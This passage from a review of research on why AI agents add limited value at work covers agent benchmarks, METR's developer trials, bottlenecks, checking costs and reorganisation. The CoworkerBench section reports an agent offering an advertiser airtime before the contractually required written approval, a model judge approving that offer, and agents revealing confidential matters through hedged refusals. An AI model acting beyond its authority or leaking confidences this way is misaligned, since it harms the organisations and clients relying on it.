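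Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, based eight tasks on real events at the company. One task was to assess a product's shelf life, and another was to audit a change in supplier. For each task, the experts chose the files they thought an agent would need, typically about nine. Three models then did the tasks with all the employee's files and with each expert's selection, in 192 runs total. The table gives the percentage of scoring criteria the models met.

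| | All the employee's files | Experts' selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5 | 85.8 | 6.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3 | 78.1 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7 | 66.7 | 7.0 |
| Average | 68.0 | 76.7 | 8.7 |

The whole difference came from finding the right evidence. Agents read the evidence they needed for 72.8% of the criteria when they had all the files, and for 90.4% when they had the experts' selection. In both cases, they met about five-sixths of the criteria whose evidence they had read.

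This result partly supports both explanations. An organisation could raise its agents' scores by choosing files for them, as the context explanation predicts. But the agents already had permission to open every file, and an employer would expect a person with the same access to find the right ones. The agents' failure to do so is therefore a lack of capability, in the wide sense that includes gathering information.

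The choice of model mattered more than the choice of files. With all the files, Opus 5 scored 79.5%, higher than either of the other models with the experts' help. The result was the opposite in TILES, where the weakest model with the notes easily beat the strongest one without them. This is probably because models without the notes in TILES had no way to learn private facts, whereas models in this experiment could always look for them. Giving agents access to information may therefore help most at first, after which the model's ability to search and reason matters more.

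Giving agents the right files didn't remove the need for a better model either. Agents that received the files the experts selected still failed about 200 of 864 scored criteria. They hadn't read the evidence in 63 of those failures, but in the other roughly two-thirds they had apparently read it and still got the answer wrong.

The experiment is too small to show precisely how much choosing files helps. Hua and Lian put the 95% interval for the average gain at 1.0 to 15.6 points. In one task, defending a validation, the experts' selection lowered the pass rate by 13 points even though agents found the evidence just as often. When the two experts chose files for the same task, the resulting scores differed by 6.6 points on average, so "the right context" partly depends on who chooses it.

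### Finding the work as well as the files

In *AutoBuddy*, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) made the search harder by not telling the agent what its tasks were. They simulated a company and hid 120 tasks in the email, chats, calendars and files of 44 employees. An agent first had to identify the work an employee owed other people, ignoring requests that somebody had already answered or that were meant for a colleague. It then had to do that work. Seventeen models, run with the same agent software, scored between 0.23 and 0.70 out of 1.

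Models of different strength lost credit at different stages. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to find 60 of the 120 tasks, which accounted for 65% of the credit it lost. Mid-strength models found most tasks but often stopped before carrying them out. The strongest models lost most of their credit while carrying out the tasks, usually when they had to change records in business systems such as sales or finance software.

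Missing instructions probably didn't cause those last failures. Before running any agent, the researchers ran an automatic check that each request stated the details its correct outcome depended on, such as the recipients or the document to change. The simulated company also contained the records and rules. But a real company's records would have more contradictions and gaps, so missing facts would probably cause more trouble there.

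### Knowing what is not the agent's to decide

An agent can find all the relevant facts and do the technical work perfectly, yet still make a promise that only its manager may make. *Harder Than the Task* distinguished this organisational difficulty from technical difficulty. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with it, tests organisational difficulty by putting agents through 100 simulated workdays in 60 occupations. The technical work is easy, but language models play 482 colleagues who have their own roles and goals and sometimes want things that the agent shouldn't give them.

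The agent starts the day with a folder like one a new employee might get, and receives work by email, chat and calendar. Another model grades each day against a list of checks. Each check records where the agent could have learned what the company expected, so in principle no failure is due to information the agent couldn't have found.

In one task, the agent schedules programmes for a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a show in which an advertiser had bought time. Under the advertiser's contract, which is in the agent's files, nobody may offer a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra did this task three times and rebuilt the schedule correctly, but two of those times it offered the slot before the manager had agreed in writing, and the advertiser began to treat it as available.

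| What the check requires | Average of 11 models | Three strongest configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work that the agent can do alone | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| Organisational judgment, apart from discretion | 76.3% | 89.2% |
| Discretion and fairness | 61.3% | 74.1% |

Even the best model was unreliable. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 84.0% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 50.0% every time. For the 34.0% it passed only once or twice, the folder, files and scripted events were the same in each attempt, though its colleagues chose some of their own words. Because it succeeded at least once on each of these tasks with the information available, missing context is a poor explanation for its failures on them.

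In the most common failure of discretion, an agent refused to share something confidential but hedged in a way that revealed what it was.

An instruction never to offer airtime without written approval would very probably have prevented the mistake with the advertiser, so a supporter of the context explanation could say that these agents lacked clearly stated rules. But the contract already contained the rule, and a company could repeat every such limit in its instructions only if it thought of them all in advance. When the models acted as judges, their verdicts also went against the rule. Fable 5.2's verdict noted that the agent had made the offer before the sales manager answered, but approved it because "the slot is hers to schedule". That is a reasonable general view of what a scheduler may do, but the company's own rule should have overridden it.

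Greater capability doesn't seem to help equally with every part of the work. When models used more reasoning effort, they failed to do required things 30% less often, but did forbidden things only 10% less often. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index correlated strongly with performance on most checks (0.87), but only weakly with keeping confidences (0.30). The result for confidences depends on just 36 checks, and human reviewers agreed with the grading model less often on those (81.7% of answers) than on the others (93.6%). If this result holds up, waiting for a more capable model would be an unreliable way to get one that keeps confidences.

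The scores don't show how often agents would make such mistakes in ordinary office work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. Several of the researchers work for Mercor, which has a commercial interest in such results.

People also found the simulated workdays hard. Fifty-four professionals took the agent's place on some of them, and those without an AI assistant passed only 39.6% of the checks. Their scores are best treated as a minimum, because the company was new to them and its clock ran eight times faster than real time. On the tasks that allow a comparison, the average agent outscored professionals, most of whom had an AI assistant, by 26 percentage points on technical checks and 21 points on organisational checks other than discretion. Its one-point lead on discretion could be due to chance.

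The best evidence for the context side in this experiment is the professionals' own explanations. They explained 286 of the checks they had missed, and said that in their own jobs they would certainly or probably have met 204 of them. Some of that improvement would come from having more time, and some from knowing the company. The agents might also improve with familiarity, but each task lasts a single day, so nobody knows how many of the company's limits an agent would learn in two weeks.

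## Field data, and limits that are neither capability nor context

Benchmarks and simulated workdays can show why an agent fails, but not whether a team that uses AI gets more done. To find that out, researchers have to observe people doing their own work. The best-known experiment of this kind found that AI slowed people down, and some of the likely reasons were unrelated to the model's ability or the project information it had.

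### METR's developer trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the projects were ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for about five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

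The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The trial measured the change in time due to AI:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

The developers forecast that AI would reduce their completion time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had saved them 20%. The measured result was a 19% increase, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw average times differed by 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

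Becker and colleagues then examined 21 possible causes, using screen recordings, interviews and surveys, and found evidence for five. They call this analysis speculative because the trial was too small to test each cause separately. The last column of the table relates the five causes to the two main explanations. This comparison is not in the paper.

| Likely cause | Evidence | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|
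| Unreliable output | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work | Capability |
| Unwritten knowledge of the code | Developers said the AI didn't use important tacit knowledge | Mostly context |
| Large, complex projects | Developers said AI did worse in such projects | Either |
| Developers' familiarity with the projects | AI slowed them more on tasks they knew better | Neither |
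| Over-optimism about AI | Developers expected AI to save time and still thought so afterwards | Neither |

Unreliable output and missing context can't fully explain the slowdown, because developers who were allowed to use AI could have left it off if they knew it would waste their time. Some may have knowingly worked more slowly because AI made the work less tiring, but the evidence for that is unclear. The slowdown probably also depended on the developers' mistaken belief, even after many hours, that AI was helping. An employer could prevent some of this lost time without a better model or better documentation by measuring which tasks AI actually speeds up.

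Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. Someone starting a new project or working in unfamiliar code might save a lot of time with the same tools.

### The follow-up studies

A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. This problem became much worse in the next trial, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they held back some tasks for this reason. Others refused to take part, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

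The ten returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). The returning group's result changed from 19% more time to 18% less, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, describes it as essentially unchanged.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. It calls the data "very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement. If the improvement was real, better tools probably caused much of it, since the returning developers presumably had as much unwritten knowledge as before. Newer agents may have been better at inferring some of that knowledge from the code, though.

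Saving time is also different from creating value. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, depending on the question. One likely reason is that people take on less important tasks because AI has made them quick. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard that once would have taken too long, even if the project hardly needs one.

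Even the lower estimates may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and participants in the first trial had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could view public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### Bottlenecks

A large gain in one part of a process can produce a much smaller gain overall. If AI makes a share *p* of the process *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process runs

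1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. This is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up 60% of a process tenfold, the result is 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Speeding up the same 60% a hundredfold would raise this only to 2.46, and no model could raise it above 2.5 without helping with the other 40%. This limit holds even if the model has all the context it needs and never makes a mistake.

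The formula describes one piece of work that passes through each stage in turn. When different people handle each stage, speeding up one stage with AI may not raise a team's weekly output at all. Suppose a laboratory's theorists produce ten hypotheses a week and its experimenters can test ten. If AI lets the theorists produce thirty, the experimenters still test ten and the backlog grows by twenty a week. The laboratory benefits only if the theorists choose better hypotheses or some of them help with the experiments.

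In a survey reported in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of the 637 respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. It also didn't assess the hypotheses, and if many are poor, the backlog is partly a capability problem. Anthropic also considers laboratory work the limit in biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic*.

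Software companies have a similar problem with code review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared changes at companies that adopted AI coding tools with changes at companies that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents increased lines of code written by 30% and pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted for review, by 23%. But completed work items rose only slightly. That rise could be due to chance, and the estimates rule out one of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and led to revisions more often.

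Research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found larger gains that also shrank at each stage, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Developers using AI increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. If all the extra code were useful, Amdahl's law would imply coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release, since 1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8) is 1.3. But some of the extra work was probably less useful, because app stores received more new releases without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

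### The cost of checking

The need for more revisions suggests that some AI-written code was worse, so part of the review problem comes from the model's limited capability. But a better model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because people may keep checking work that no longer needs to be checked.

In the earlier example, a team has 30 reports that each take three and a half hours to check. A perfect model would cut the team's total from 125 hours to 105, and the team would spend all 105 checking reports that contain no mistakes. It can't safely stop checking until it has good evidence that the model is reliable.

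Checking AI output already takes up much of the time that scientists save by using AI. Codreanu told Hall that, among those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time on checking and 46% spend more than a quarter. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that academic scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request required greater scientific expertise. The study's figures leave out any checking that scientists did outside ChatGPT.

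*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that Codreanu doesn't expect this "verification tax" to disappear as models improve, because clinical tests and repeated experiments are part of the scientific method. A computer can check a formal proof, but a biologist may have to make a predicted protein to find out what it does. In such cases, the laboratory bottleneck also limits checking.

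Undetected errors can also create problems for other people. *Vibe Coding* describes data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than individual output. These growth rates don't show whether there was still a net gain. A threefold rise in incidents does little harm if they were rare and minor, but a lot if each one stops customers from paying.

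### Reorganisation and the J-curve

Managers can relieve a bottleneck by moving people to the slow stage, and can decide which work no longer needs checking. If they don't, a company may get little from a model even when it is good enough and has the right information. Barres and colleagues suggest that organisational difficulty is one reason for AI's modest economic effects. Reorganising could also reduce that difficulty, for example by giving one person authority that three people now share.

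In *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses*, Poquiz and Nguyen (2026) describe a study they did with Diane Coyle and Rebecca Riley. They used a British survey to score firms' management practices in 2020 and then looked at which firms were using AI in 2023. The score covered how firms responded to problems, tracked performance, set targets, and hired and promoted staff. Firms with higher scores were more likely to adopt AI, even after controlling for productivity, size, age, industry and location. Tracking performance and setting targets mattered most.

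Management practices were less than half as strongly linked to the use of cloud computing as to the use of AI, and had no clear link to the use of robotics or specialised software. Poquiz and Nguyen think AI depends more on management mainly because people have to evaluate and interpret its output. They acknowledge that the technologies were at different stages of maturity, which could explain some of the difference.

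The study is only indirect evidence about value, because it shows which firms started using AI, not how much they gained. It measured management three years earlier, so AI is unlikely to have caused the better management, but something else may have caused both the better management and the use of AI. For instance, a firm that tracks its performance closely may also have better data, which would support the context explanation too.

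Even a successful reorganisation can reduce output at first. Productivity falls while a firm retrains people and redesigns its work, then rises above its old level, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a team of ten people produces ten units a year. It assigns two people to redesign the work around AI, and AI makes the other eight 10% more productive, so output falls to 8.8 units. The next year the two return to their usual work, the new process makes all ten people 40% more productive than before the change, and output rises to 14 units.

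An employer that measured only the first year would conclude that AI had failed. The MIT report behind the "95%" figure measured returns six months after a pilot, possibly during such a dip. But people can also use the J-curve to excuse projects that never recover, because the early results look the same as those of projects that do. Managers who expect a dip should therefore say in advance when output should recover and by how much.

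### What adoption and revenue can show

In early 2026 DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity, reported that 92.7% of software developers used AI coding tools at least monthly and that they saved 3.9 hours a week by their own estimates. That is about a tenth of a 40-hour week. The figures don't show why the saving isn't larger. The tools might be too weak or have too little information about the company's code, or developers might finish sooner and then wait longer for a review.

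Counting firms that use AI is even less informative. The 40% of organisations in the MIT report that had implemented a general-purpose model could include both a firm that gives employees a chatbot and one that has redesigned its work around agents.

AI companies' revenue measures what customers pay, which can differ from the value they get. A customer might pay for a year of failed experiments, or pay $20 for help worth $2,000. Revenue can also fall as value rises. The harness change that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score also cut its output, so a customer paying by the output token would have got a better result for less money. Growing revenue is some evidence that customers find AI useful, since few would keep paying for something that never helped, but it doesn't show what stops them from gaining more.

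### When a better model arrives

The rival explanations make different predictions about what happens when an organisation gets a better model and changes nothing else.

| Main limit | Effect of a better model | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | More acceptable work, even on tasks where the old model had all the facts | A better harness |
| Context | Little change on tasks that depend on facts the model can't reach | Giving the old model those facts |
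| Bottlenecks | Faster work at AI's stage and a longer queue after it, but little more finished output | More capacity at the slow stage |
| Checking | Fewer errors, but as many hours spent checking | Cheaper checks, or evidence that fewer are necessary |
| Lack of reorganisation | Small gains in most firms, and larger ones in firms that have already changed how they work | Redesigning the work around the old model |

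Several limits can apply at once, and a capable enough model might remove more than one of them. It could find facts that an earlier model missed, or do some of the reviewing itself if the organisation allowed it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that comes close to this test for individuals. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The capability explanation predicts a speed-up like this, but everyone had the same self-contained task with an easily measured result, so most of the other limits could hardly have affected the speed-up.

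METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up research across the organisation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence that bottlenecks do not always absorb most of the gain.

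The size of the effect is uncertain, since METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic has presumably reorganised much of its work around its own models, so its experience doesn't show what a better model would do for a company that hasn't done so.

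A company could find out whether a new model helps by giving it to randomly chosen teams while the rest keep the old one. It would need to record how long work waits at each stage, how much time people spend checking it, and how much finished work customers accept. If the teams with the new model wrote more code but released no more software, hiring another reviewer might help more than buying the next model.
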